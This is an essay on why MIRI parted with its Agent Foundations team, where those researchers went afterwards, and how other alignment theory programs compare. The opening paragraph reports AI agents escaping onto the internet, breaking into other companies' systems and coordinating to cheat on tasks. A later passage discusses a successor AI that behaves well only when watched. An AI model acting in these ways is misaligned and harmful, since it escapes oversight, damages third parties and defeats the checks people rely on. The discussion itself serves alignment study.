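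*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary in September 2026 with a giveaway of a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". It describes AI agents that automated hours of programming work, Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Groups of these agents also chose leaders and coordinated to cheat on tasks. In 2022 MIRI's leaders had to support their pessimism largely with theoretical arguments and the field's lack of progress, but they can now also point to what AI systems have done. Soares found some hope in the OpenAI incident because it let the public see part of what he had been warning about without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

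## Why did MIRI part with its Agent Foundations team in 2024?

In January 2024 MIRI promised to continue its alignment research, and in June it announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving. It did not report a setback in the team's work either time. By June, its leaders thought other work would be more useful, and two of them had come to doubt that people with present-day abilities should attempt alignment at all.

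### Less hope in research, more in politics

MIRI's leaders had always known that a treaty against dangerous AI would be hard to enact and enforce. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that until recently they had put much more hope in a technical solution, in which someone would align an AI and use it to stop dangerous ones from spreading. They changed their minds because they had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because their own attempts to reach the public had gone fairly well.

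The political hope was less than a year old. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and published his TIME essay in March. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the essay was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio then warned the public about AI. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Malo Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking them how likely they thought doomsday was.

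MIRI now found the situation a little less bleak than a year before, entirely because of this change in public debate. It wanted governments to halt the training of larger models or, if they wouldn't agree to that yet, to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

Research came third on MIRI's list of objectives, and the category included studies supporting the policy work as well as alignment. MIRI said in a footnote that the Agent Foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that nobody had tried to expand it. In 2019, MIRI had planned to hire about ten more research staff within two years, so by this time its leaders were maintaining the theorists' work but no longer relying on it.

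In her printed dissent, Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but did not expect much success with regulators in the next one to three years. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a consensus among researchers. She thought these audiences, along with governments' scientific advisers, needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than philosophical arguments written for the public. She also thought MIRI should spend the next year or two working out how to regulate AI using scientifically sound measurements, an unsolved problem in safety standards.

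Thiergart, the best-documented advocate of research inside MIRI, was defending research in general more than the theorists' work. She wanted MIRI to hire more experimentalists, and she mentioned agent foundations only as experience MIRI could draw on to build theoretical frameworks for regulators.

She got part of what she wanted in April, when MIRI launched a technical AI governance team to examine AI companies' safety policies, answer governments' requests for comment and design better standards. Stewart reported that the team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett and would grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. He also wrote that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programs. MIRI was therefore hiring governance researchers two months before the theorists left.

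### What MIRI and Demski said in the summer

In its June newsletter, MIRI attributed the separation to the views of Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the Agent Foundations team. AI had advanced rapidly in recent years, and they had become steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", so they had turned to other priorities. Before choosing a full separation, senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it independent with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, the charity that receives and administers a group's donations. MIRI had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, but decided against one for the team.

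MIRI blamed this retreat on a lack of time more clearly than it did the other three. Soares had attributed the end of the 2017 program to its slow progress, not to AGI being closer. In June 2024, MIRI mentioned the speed of AI progress first and did not criticize the team, whose work it called "stellar". Employers usually praise people who are leaving, so the compliment is weak evidence. The reference to AI progress is stronger evidence, because MIRI could have announced the separation without giving a reason.

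Demski published his account in August, a little over a month after he lost his job. He wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and he didn't mention timelines. The two accounts are compatible, since the change of strategy was partly a response to timelines, but Demski's makes it clearer that the researchers did not choose to leave. He also reported that several people inside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so some of his former colleagues evidently still thought agent foundations was the best use of his time. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI staff generally believed the research had failed, though Demski did not say who these people were or whether any of them were involved in the decision.

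### Why would supporters of a pause give up theory?

MIRI had just let its theorists go, even though it was campaigning for a pause. A pause would give slow research more time, so an organization that campaigns for one should value theory more than an organization that expects no pause.

In the discussion under the June newsletter, a reader could see why agent foundations no longer suited MIRI, but asked why it wouldn't at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems that people will have to solve eventually. The reader thought the point of a pause was to use the extra time for something in particular. Even if the plan was to wait for a generation of "superbabies", children whose parents had selected or edited their genes for high intelligence, the reader argued that MIRI should want to give those children as much earlier work as possible.

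Another participant made the same point by describing progress before the deadline as the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers have useful insights. On this view, a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful alignment research during it, and a campaign for a pause and a theory program each make the other more valuable.

Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He personally thought it was better for the world that the research existed. He divided projects into four categories, based on whether they were alignment work or other work, and whether they would be valuable with or without a pause. He said MIRI was open to promising projects in all four categories if they suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen elsewhere.

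This reply makes the decision harder to explain in one way, because MIRI saw a place for alignment research that would pay off only after a pause, and a slow theory program seems to fit that description. If a shortage of time had been the leaders' only objection, agent foundations should have been a leading candidate. Bensinger gave no examples of such research, and another reader asked him what sort of alignment work might qualify and how high MIRI's standard was.

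A better defense of MIRI's decision than Bensinger's is that a pause can lower the value of the next few years of theory work, even though it raises the value of the program as a whole. In the earlier example, with nine years to the deadline and research that needs 50 years on average, a five-year break at the start would cut the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.08. With a 50-year pause, the same break would cut it only from 0.69 to 0.66. Someone confident of a long pause could reasonably spend the years before it on politics and return to theory afterwards.

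This defense has two weaknesses. MIRI was far from confident of a pause and called its own policy work very unlikely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that people can restart the research after five years without losing any knowledge. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world could do this work in 2024, and if they find other careers, later researchers may have to rediscover much of what they knew.

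Another participant in the discussion had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. That argument has become stronger. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), pointed readers to a memo about an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős. A theory program with well-posed questions could now give some of them to such a model. However, Soares and Yudkowsky's standing objection to this plan is that nobody would know how to check an AI's proposed solution to alignment.

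### Leaving alignment to smarter people

They make a similar objection to solutions that people propose, so they want humanity to enhance its own intelligence before attempting alignment. One method would be "uploading", or running a copy of a person's mind on a computer.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the reasoning. They think present-day researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't consider it unsolvable. Worse, they think a researcher's belief in a solution is poor evidence that it works. Alchemists were often sure, wrongly, that they were close to making gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and try again, but a failed experiment with superintelligence could kill everyone, so researchers would have to know beforehand that they were right.

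A calculation with invented numbers shows why this worries them. Suppose one in a hundred proposed solutions is correct, and researchers accept 90 percent of the correct ones but also 10 percent of the wrong ones. An accepted solution has only about an 8 percent chance of being correct, because wrong proposals are so much more common. If more careful people accepted the same share of correct proposals but only one in a thousand of the wrong ones, the chance would rise to about 90 percent.

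Extra time helps much less with this problem. If the researchers had 500 years but kept making errors at the same rate, they would produce more proposals, and 92 percent of those they accepted would still be wrong. In terms of the formula, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt both that the research could finish in time and that people could rely on the finished theory, and no pause would remove the second doubt.

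Agent foundations is exposed to it too, even though mathematicians can check its proofs. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether those assumptions describe a real machine, and a mistake in that judgment can be as deadly as a mistake in the proof.

The book's website cites Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity from very little data, long before anyone could see its effects in satellite clocks. Soares and Yudkowsky hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves and would no longer expect an idea to work when it won't. They think that even then, a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

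Yudkowsky was blunter in a discussion with Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* divides alignment researchers into "Prosers", who mainly trust experiments on current systems, and "Poets", who mainly trust theory. It initially classed Yudkowsky as a typical Poet, but he rejected the label. He thought people couldn't solve alignment on paper or by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous. His message was to "back off and augment" rather than back off and solve the problem with a clever theory.

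Kosoy wants a pause for the opposite reason. Kosoy argues in the review that people should stop making AI more capable and think long and hard, because they are "very far from exhausting" what they can learn from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms. Kosoy is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because Kosoy expects AGI later than either Yudkowsky or Christiano does, and partly because of confidence in infra-Bayesianism and the work that builds on it. Two people with a strong interest in the mathematics of agents therefore agreed that AI development should stop but disagreed completely about whether anyone should do theory in the meantime.

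When Kosoy asked how enhanced people would solve alignment, Yudkowsky said they could do it however they liked. He had guesses, but any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". This nearly answers the reader who wanted to give the superbabies as much earlier work as possible, since Yudkowsky seems to think that people who are ready for the problem won't need much of that work.

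That is probably too dismissive, even on his own assumptions. Suppose the research would take people of present ability 200 years on average, a pause lasts 50 years, and enhanced researchers take over after the first 25 years and work ten times as fast. Without enhancement, ordinary researchers working through the whole pause would succeed with probability 0.22. The probability would be 0.71 if nobody worked on alignment until the enhanced researchers arrived, and 0.75 if ordinary researchers also worked during the first 25 years. Most of the chance of success in this example comes from enhancement, as Yudkowsky expects. But a small team of theorists costs very little compared with a program to enhance human intelligence, and four percentage points would matter a great deal if human survival depended on them.

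Another participant in the discussion with Kosoy made the same point using the history of physics. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics or relativity themselves, yet they did useful work once others had done so. Someone who is good at extending a theory may not be good at developing a new one. If the same is true of enhanced researchers, they would benefit from having earlier foundational work to build on.

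One commenter on the June newsletter feared that people enhanced to be very intelligent might feel contempt for everyone else, as humans often do for animals, or grow bitter if bullied for being genetically modified. If Anyone Builds It answers that enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as other humans. It recommends starting with visibly kind people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions, and it accepts that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

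Another reader asked, under a copy of MIRI's January update, why someone who held this view would campaign for more time instead of just working on uploading. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that enhancement can't win a race against AI companies that may be only a few years from superintelligence. They also say it is very uncertain whether enhancement will work, and want people to pursue several other options that don't involve AI. After leaving MIRI, Gretta Duleba (2026) explained in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI as a whole doesn't want to halt AI research forever, so people will eventually need a technical solution to alignment.

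### Pessimism, a verdict on the research, or something else

MIRI's leaders showed little interest in hosting the team, which suggests that a shortage of time was not their only reason for parting with it. If it had been, they would have wanted the team to resume its work under a pause, and so would have had a reason to keep it together. People at MIRI probably did not generally consider agent foundations a mistake either, since Bensinger thought it good for the world that the research existed and several people there told Demski to carry on with it. But neither fact shows what Soares and Yudkowsky themselves thought of the research.

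The belief in enhancement is a third position, more pessimistic about present-day researchers than about any agenda or date. Someone who holds it can admire a theory program and want a pause of many decades, yet still not expect the program's current members to succeed in that time. This resolves most of the puzzle about Soares's and Yudkowsky's personal views.

Yudkowsky's general pessimism can't fully explain why MIRI parted with the team, because it applies to all alignment research by people of ordinary ability. He rejected experiments on weak systems as firmly as he rejected theory. Yet MIRI kept sponsoring other alignment work after the team left, and in December 2025 said it still supported a small amount in-house. Leaders who thought all such work equally hopeless would have had no reason to keep some of it and drop the rest. So when Bensinger said they lacked hope in agent foundations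 "in particular", he meant that they thought it less promising than the work MIRI kept. MIRI has not explained what that judgment was based on.

Lack of time before AGI is still the best-supported reason for this retreat. MIRI gave that reason at the time, and it fits the 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, whose median forecast put AGI nine years away. But if strategic pessimism were the whole explanation, a pause would have revived the leaders' interest in the team. Their statements suggest that they would have returned to alignment but wanted smarter people to work on it.

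### Money, time, sponsors and fit

MIRI could have afforded to keep the theorists. In late 2024 MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves and to spend at most $7 million in 2025. The team's departure had presumably improved these figures slightly. If the theorists had stayed, at an invented cost of $750,000 a year, MIRI would have started 2025 with about $15.6 million, enough to meet its target of two years' reserves at the higher rate of spending.

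MIRI's later spending supports the same conclusion. It rose from a projected $5.6 million in 2024 to about $7.1 million in 2025 as MIRI grew in other areas. For 2026 MIRI budgeted $2.3 million for research, most of it for work on governance. When large gifts roughly tripled its reserves in early 2026, MIRI spoke of new hires and more ambitious plans but did not mention bringing back a theory team.

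MIRI was shorter on its leaders' time than on money. Soares and Yudkowsky were in demand as speakers and were soon writing a book, and any time they spent on the team's mathematics was taken from that work. This is a good explanation of why they stopped sponsoring the team but a poor one of why the team had to leave, because experienced researchers need little supervision and a fiscal sponsor gives even less. Making the decision also took up time, as Demski complained.

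The team's dependence on two sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, probably mattered more. During the December 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that particular people and groups at MIRI champion particular projects, and that a project had a chance only if its owner had a clear and ambitious vision. Garrabrant and Demski had a vision, but their sponsors decided MIRI's priorities. Once both sponsors lost interest, someone else in the leadership would have had to take the team on. Bensinger's phrase "aggregate hope" suggests that the leaders added up their separate opinions and found too little enthusiasm. The same research, with the same prospects, might have survived under different sponsors.

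This also helps explain the timing. The sponsors had given up their own technical research by mid-2022, but the team stayed for two more years. In 2022 MIRI had no better plan, so it lost little by continuing to fund work its leaders had only slight hope for. By 2024 it had a mission that needed staff and management, and it was less willing to keep a team that had lost its sponsors.

MIRI's new mission was also awkward for theorists. Some readers of the newsletter thought a split would suit both sides, since MIRI could take more controversial political positions without tying the research to them, and the researchers could seek money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. The person who had drafted the open letter came to agree after talking with the team and never published it. This person decided that the theorists would be better off raising their own funds and setting their own agenda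 than staying in an organization that wasn't hopeful about their work. The split may also have helped MIRI's message. In 2026, one reader was surprised to learn that MIRI still did some alignment research, having understood MIRI to say that alignment was too hard without a pause.

Poor fit is the most likely reason that MIRI refused to host the team on separate funds, since this would have taken little of its money or its leaders' attention. This is only a guess, because MIRI had hosted AI Impacts on the same terms and said only that parting ways with the theorists "made the most sense".

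## What happened to the researchers and their work after MIRI?

The theorists did not share an employer for about two years after they left MIRI at the end of June 2024. By early September 2026, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant were colleagues again at Resolution, a new nonprofit far richer than MIRI, where they were working on much the same problems.

In August 2024 Demski had been applying for grants and looking for jobs but had no funding yet. He wrote that for his own "sanity & happiness" he was mostly taking a break from worrying about funding and getting back to research. He also opened a Patreon account, though he didn't expect it to become his main income. His highest support level was $50 until a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people at that level to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up for it.

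Other people tried to find a home for the whole team. The person who had drafted the open letter against the separation spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship and advising the researchers on how to form an organization. This looked likely to work for most of them as individuals, but they hadn't settled on a leader or a common agenda. Another participant in the discussion thought they shouldn't try very hard to agree on an agenda, because theorists do best when they follow their own judgment and an organization should only host them and make it easy to work together. That approach may be good for research, but it gives donors no single plan to assess.

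Supporters later created AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. AFFINE raised relatively little, and its organizers still expected the researchers to apply for funding individually. They said they would be glad if a more structured organization took over. In 2024 MIRI had decided against hosting the team on separately raised funds. AFFINE's experience suggests this might not have kept the team together for long, although donors might have given more to a group that still had MIRI's name.

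Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI had once highlighted, already had some support from other funders, but not on a large scale. Shortly before the team left MIRI, ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel. Gergely Szucs was continuing related work, including an attempt to interpret quantum physics with the theory. ALTER called this research promising but reported no new concrete results, and it was still applying for money to support Kosoy's work.

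### When to trust a successor

After leaving MIRI, Demski kept working on the question from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on tiling agents. He asked when a self-modifying agent will preserve certain properties, especially those that make it safe. He also framed the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another.

A "tiling" agent could change everything about itself except whatever makes it safe, although the name suggests copying. The hard part is getting the agent to trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself.

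An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. An AI makes the right choice 70 percent of the time and could hand its work to a successor that would be right 90 percent of the time. It values a right choice at 1, a wrong one at 0, and a successor with a different goal at minus 10. With a 5 percent chance of a different goal, handing over is worth about 0.36 per choice, compared with 0.70 for carrying on alone. The AI should hand over only if that chance is below about 1.8 percent, or about 1 in 5,000 if the loss were 1,000. Watching the successor for a while can't easily establish such a low figure, especially if the successor is clever enough to behave well when watched.

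People face the same calculation when they decide whether to let an AI act for them. Demski hoped to learn both when AI systems would want to preserve their safe properties and when people can justifiably trust AI.

His question therefore hardly changed after he left MIRI, though in *Understanding Trust* (2025) he and two colleagues turned from proofs to probabilities. The results they sketched are modest after so many years, but the research looks slow rather than discredited, because the question matters for any AI that helps design its own replacement.

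Demski also expected to continue what he called deconfusion, the word Soares had used in 2018 to describe MIRI's research. He thought confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still what held AI safety back. But he wanted to drop MIRI's secrecy. He planned to write more for the public and perhaps for academic journals, and he had begun to let anyone join some of his research calls.

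### A large grant for a broad portfolio

On June 10, 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, joined with Timaeus, a group that develops mathematical theories of how neural networks learn, to launch a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, had been the institute's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues warned that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that alignment might not be ready.

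Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described Resolution's plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Resolution said all of these bets could fail. Its founders hoped that a single success would give people more confidence in an AI before they trained it, and that partial successes in different areas would fill each other's gaps. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and planned to use AI heavily to speed up the research.

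Agent foundations had a small place in this plan. The founders listed it under game theory, beside mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people or machines that pursue their own ends. They described agent foundations as an ambitious agenda with distant goals, and expected that some of its deeper ideas could be combined with existing ways of training language models. They also wrote that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how developers do deep learning at the largest scale.

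By early July, Resolution had announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at first. Of that, $108 million was guaranteed, and the other $52 million depended on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organizations first talked.

Open Philanthropy announced on November 18, 2025, that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and said that its mission and its founding partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would continue (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The funder of the theorists' new employer is therefore the one that reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, found them mostly unimpressive and gave MIRI $500,000. The new grant is 320 times as large as the 2016 grant, and about 21 times as large as the biggest one Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI by 2020.

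In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined particular papers on logical uncertainty and self-reference. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant shouldn't be read as a new verdict on agent foundations, because it went to a whole organization that also works on learning theory, on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and on experiments with neural networks. Resolution's announcement of the grant doesn't mention agent foundations. If the organization reaches its planned size, a team of five will make up between 6 and 13 percent of the staff.

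Resolution's decision to hire the theorists is more direct evidence that someone outside MIRI saw value in their research. But an organization that backs many projects, each of which may well fail, doesn't need high expectations for any one of them. Rob Bensinger described a similarly low standard at MIRI when it still paid for the team. Irving and MIRI's leaders could therefore have thought the research about equally likely to succeed and still made opposite decisions, because Irving was looking for theory to fund and MIRI's leaders, by 2024, had a political campaign to run.

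### The new Agent Foundations team

The five members of Resolution's new Agent Foundations team are Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue research "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team" and try to create new theory for understanding minds. He recommends Garrabrant and Demski's work on embedded agency as the best explanation of why the questions matter. The work he wants to build on also includes logical induction, tiling agents, corrigibility, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism.

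Three projects were under way when Gillen wrote: one on concepts, which builds on earlier work called Condensation; one on trust and legitimacy, which is related to *Understanding Trust*; and one on finding better foundations for game theory. He also wants to leave plenty of room for exploration and for curiosity about old questions in philosophy, economics and mathematics. He thinks researchers who lack this curiosity easily drift away from the deepest confusions, which someone will eventually have to resolve.

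Gillen's practical argument for the research resembles the one Soares and Fallenstein made in 2014. In most kinds of engineering, he writes, people can reason precisely about situations they haven't seen and design for them. A bridge builder can calculate the effect of a load the bridge has never carried. AI developers can't do this for a superintelligence that has kept learning, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Gillen thinks agent foundations could help them ask more precise questions about how such a system would behave.

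Gillen had worked at MIRI on a different research team. He then became an independent researcher and studied ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about within an AI's own model of the world. For example, someone might define diamonds for an AI in terms of carbon atoms, and the AI might later come to describe the world using smaller particles and no atoms. It would then need a way to tell which arrangements of particles were still diamonds. This work was vaguely agent foundations, which is how he describes most of his research, so he didn't have to change direction much to join the others.

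Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant all chose to continue their research, which is evidence that the people who did the work had not come to see it as a failure. It is hard to tell how strong that evidence is. They had spent years acquiring skills that few other employers want, so they might have preferred to continue despite private doubts rather than start again. Anyone who had lost faith and moved to another field would not be on the new team. The three are also longtime colleagues, so their decisions were not independent.

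Demski's return to the research in 2024 is better evidence of conviction than the move to Resolution, because he had no salary at the time and little prospect of one. By 2026 Resolution was offering pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, so joining it required less conviction. Even in 2024, though, he was looking for jobs, and he might have accepted one that took him away from this research.

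The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Resolution as a whole did not initially plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and its founders worried that competing for senior researchers might leave fewer opportunities for beginners. Gillen's plan to take on interns and junior researchers would partly make up for that, which matters in such a small field.

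### Working on theory without expecting it to arrive in time

Gillen is about as worried as MIRI's leaders. In January 2024 he co-wrote an essay whose title called misalignment and catastrophe "the default outcomes of training powerful AI" without fundamental advances. When he announced the new team, he wrote that its research, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon". Partly for this reason, he considers efforts to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence "generally higher priority than technical AI safety work". MIRI had ranked its own objectives in the same order in January 2024. But Gillen also sees value in "continuing to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment", which the team intends to do.

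These views are consistent. A theorist might think there is an 85 percent chance that superintelligence is five years away and a 15 percent chance that a long pause will delay it for 60 years. If the research takes 50 years on average, the formula for a research program with a deadline gives it about a 10 percent chance of finishing in the first case and a 70 percent chance in the second. The overall chance is 19 percent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility of a pause, which the theorist thinks is unlikely. This theorist could expect the work to come too late, care more about a pause than about the work, and still have a good reason to do it.

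MIRI's leaders could have accepted this calculation too, but they had to decide where an organization's staff and attention would do the most good, while Gillen only had to decide what a few theorists should do.

Soares and Yudkowsky differ more deeply from Gillen over what people of present ability can achieve. They want humanity to enhance its intelligence before it attempts alignment. Gillen doesn't discuss enhancement in his announcement or claim that the team will solve the problem, but incremental work on it makes sense only if today's researchers can find something that later ones will use.

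Irving is more hopeful than either side of that disagreement. In August 2026 he debated Yudkowsky at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. When Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align a superintelligence, Irving signaled strong disagreement, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*. Yet Irving also thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away. A near deadline has led Yudkowsky to put research aside, Irving to try to speed it up with AI, and Gillen to continue it while hoping for a delay.

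Gillen isn't sure that AI will speed up agent foundations much, though he thinks it is worth trying. Resolution's best-documented success with automated mathematics so far gives him some reason for caution. Clark reports that the AI agents working on the computer-checked proof, which took about a week, followed a 112-page plan that stayed close to the existing literature, and that the AI use cost an estimated $135,000. A theorist still looking for the right definition of trust or of a concept has no such literature to follow. Resolution's founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

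Before joining, Gillen also worried that an organization devoted to automating research might help AI companies make their systems more capable and so shorten the time left. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing AI and avoid research that could improve AI in general. But he wrote that by joining, the team did not mean to endorse all of Resolution's other work, morally or technically, and that its members expect to disagree at times with the organization's priorities. Resolution gives its research directors substantial autonomy over what their groups study and whom they hire, which should make such disagreements easier to manage. The theorists still depend on Resolution's leaders, who hope to apply the theorists' ideas to language models within a few years and who for now rely on a single funder.

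## What does each explanation imply for other theory programs?

People already use MIRI's retreat to argue about other research. In one online dispute over neglected approaches to AI safety, a commenter wrote that MIRI had stopped funding safety research because the work couldn't bear fruit in time, and that this judgment should count against other approaches with little money or staff. That overstated the facts, because MIRI still sponsored some alignment work after it parted with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024. The other person agreed that MIRI's research probably wouldn't have yielded many useful results, but was still hopeful about several other theories, most of which Yudkowsky and Soares had apparently never considered. The commenter assumed that MIRI ran out of time, which would be a problem for any slow program, while the other person assumed that MIRI had the wrong research,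 a problem other programs need not share.

### How far the lesson carries

If the failed-agenda explanation is right, MIRI's experience is a warning only to programs that share whatever caused the failure. In Wu's model of a solver who tries several approaches, with the values used earlier, one unit of unsuccessful effort cuts the expected rate of success by about two-thirds on the failed approach but by only 3 percent on an unrelated one. The two approaches share only the difficulty of the problem, and one failure is weak evidence about that.

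Any of four features of MIRI's work could have caused its research to fail. Its theorists studied idealized agents, often with unlimited computing power, and they worked far from practical machine learning. Their feedback was weak, since they judged progress largely by whether they felt less confused. The 2017 program was also secret, which cut it off from outside criticism. Secrecy can't explain the failure of the published work on agent foundations, but the other three features could have hurt both programs. Even Soares couldn't tell why the 2017 program had failed, so outsiders can hardly settle on one cause. MIRI's failure is therefore good reason for concern about a theory program that shares all four features, but only slight reason if it shares one.

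A theory's distance from machine learning is a fault only if people build AGI with something like today's methods. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful. On that assumption, a theory built closely around current networks risks being irrelevant.

If strategic pessimism explains the retreat, it is a warning to every slow program, however good its ideas. But it should persuade only people who accept both MIRI's timelines and its view of how hard alignment is. Geoffrey Irving, who leads research at Resolution, accepts the timelines. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years and that the right time to slow down is now. He is betting on theory anyway, because he thinks the mathematics that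 alignment lacks may be fairly shallow. Even if nobody has yet found a good way to model a fast reasoner that relies on rules of thumb, the right people might find one in six months or a year. He agrees that the prospects would be bad if alignment needed decades of deep theory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three years remain before the deadline, and that there is a 30 percent chance the research takes one year on average and a 70 percent chance it takes 50. The program then has about a 33 percent chance of finishing in time. Someone who was sure the research would take 50 years on average would put the chance at 6 percent and quit. The deadline is the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of beliefs about how difficult the research is.

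Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should enhance its intelligence before attempting alignment. This view counts against alignment experiments as much as theory, so it gives funders no reason to move money from theorists to experimenters.

### Singular learning theory

In simple statistical models, each setting of the parameters gives different predictions. In a neural network, vast numbers of settings give exactly the same predictions, and the usual formulas for how a model learns from data stop working. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. For an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, the theory scores each kind of solution roughly as

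F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how finely the parameters must be tuned to reach the solution. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.49 and λ = 40. The learner prefers the crude solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples, and then it switches. A developer who could foresee such switches would know when in training to intervene.

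Timaeus, whose researchers helped found Resolution, has tested this idea on real networks. In 2024 its researchers and their collaborators tracked an estimate of λ while training a small language model and found distinct stages. The model learned which words commonly follow each other before it learned to reuse patterns from earlier in a text. Resolution describes the program as one of the few in alignment that connect pure theory to applications in networks with around a billion parameters. It also acknowledges that the theory might provide controls for steering training but not the right settings, which depend on what people want the model to do.

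The program shares one weakness with MIRI's work, because its formula describes an ideal learner, which gradient descent only resembles. But its researchers can train a network and measure how close the resemblance is. MIRI's theorists had no comparable test for a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict a neural network's behavior from its internal calculations, without relying on samples, because samples can easily miss rare disasters. A developer who sees no incidents in a million conversations can't tell whether the model never tries to seize power or tries once in ten million conversations.

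*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the alternative with a puzzle about numbers. Every whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler might check 100 numbers, find 58 even and 42 odd, and guess 0.16. ARC's method starts by presuming that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore estimates that the unchecked scores sum to zero, which makes the average 16 divided by 2^30, or practically zero. If the scores behave like coin flips, the sampler will typically be off by about 0.1 and ARC's method by about 0.00003.

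The presumption could be wrong. ARC is betting that every time such an estimate fails, there is a reason that someone can find and use to correct it. It hopes to collect these reasons while a model is being trained, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that figure.

So far ARC can do this only in easy cases. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights more efficiently than sampling can. According to AIcrowd, which runs technical contests, ARC's methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The two organizations are holding a contest to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes promised by ARC for the later rounds. Trained networks are much harder because training fills them with structure. ARC's researcher writes that the group doesn't fully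 understand a single nontrivial example of how to use such structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". One optional part of the plan would detect when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture.

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks explanations of network behavior exist, but that finding them is probably not practical. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will know within six to twelve months. MIRI took about three years to conclude that the 2017 program had failed.

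### The learning-theoretic agenda

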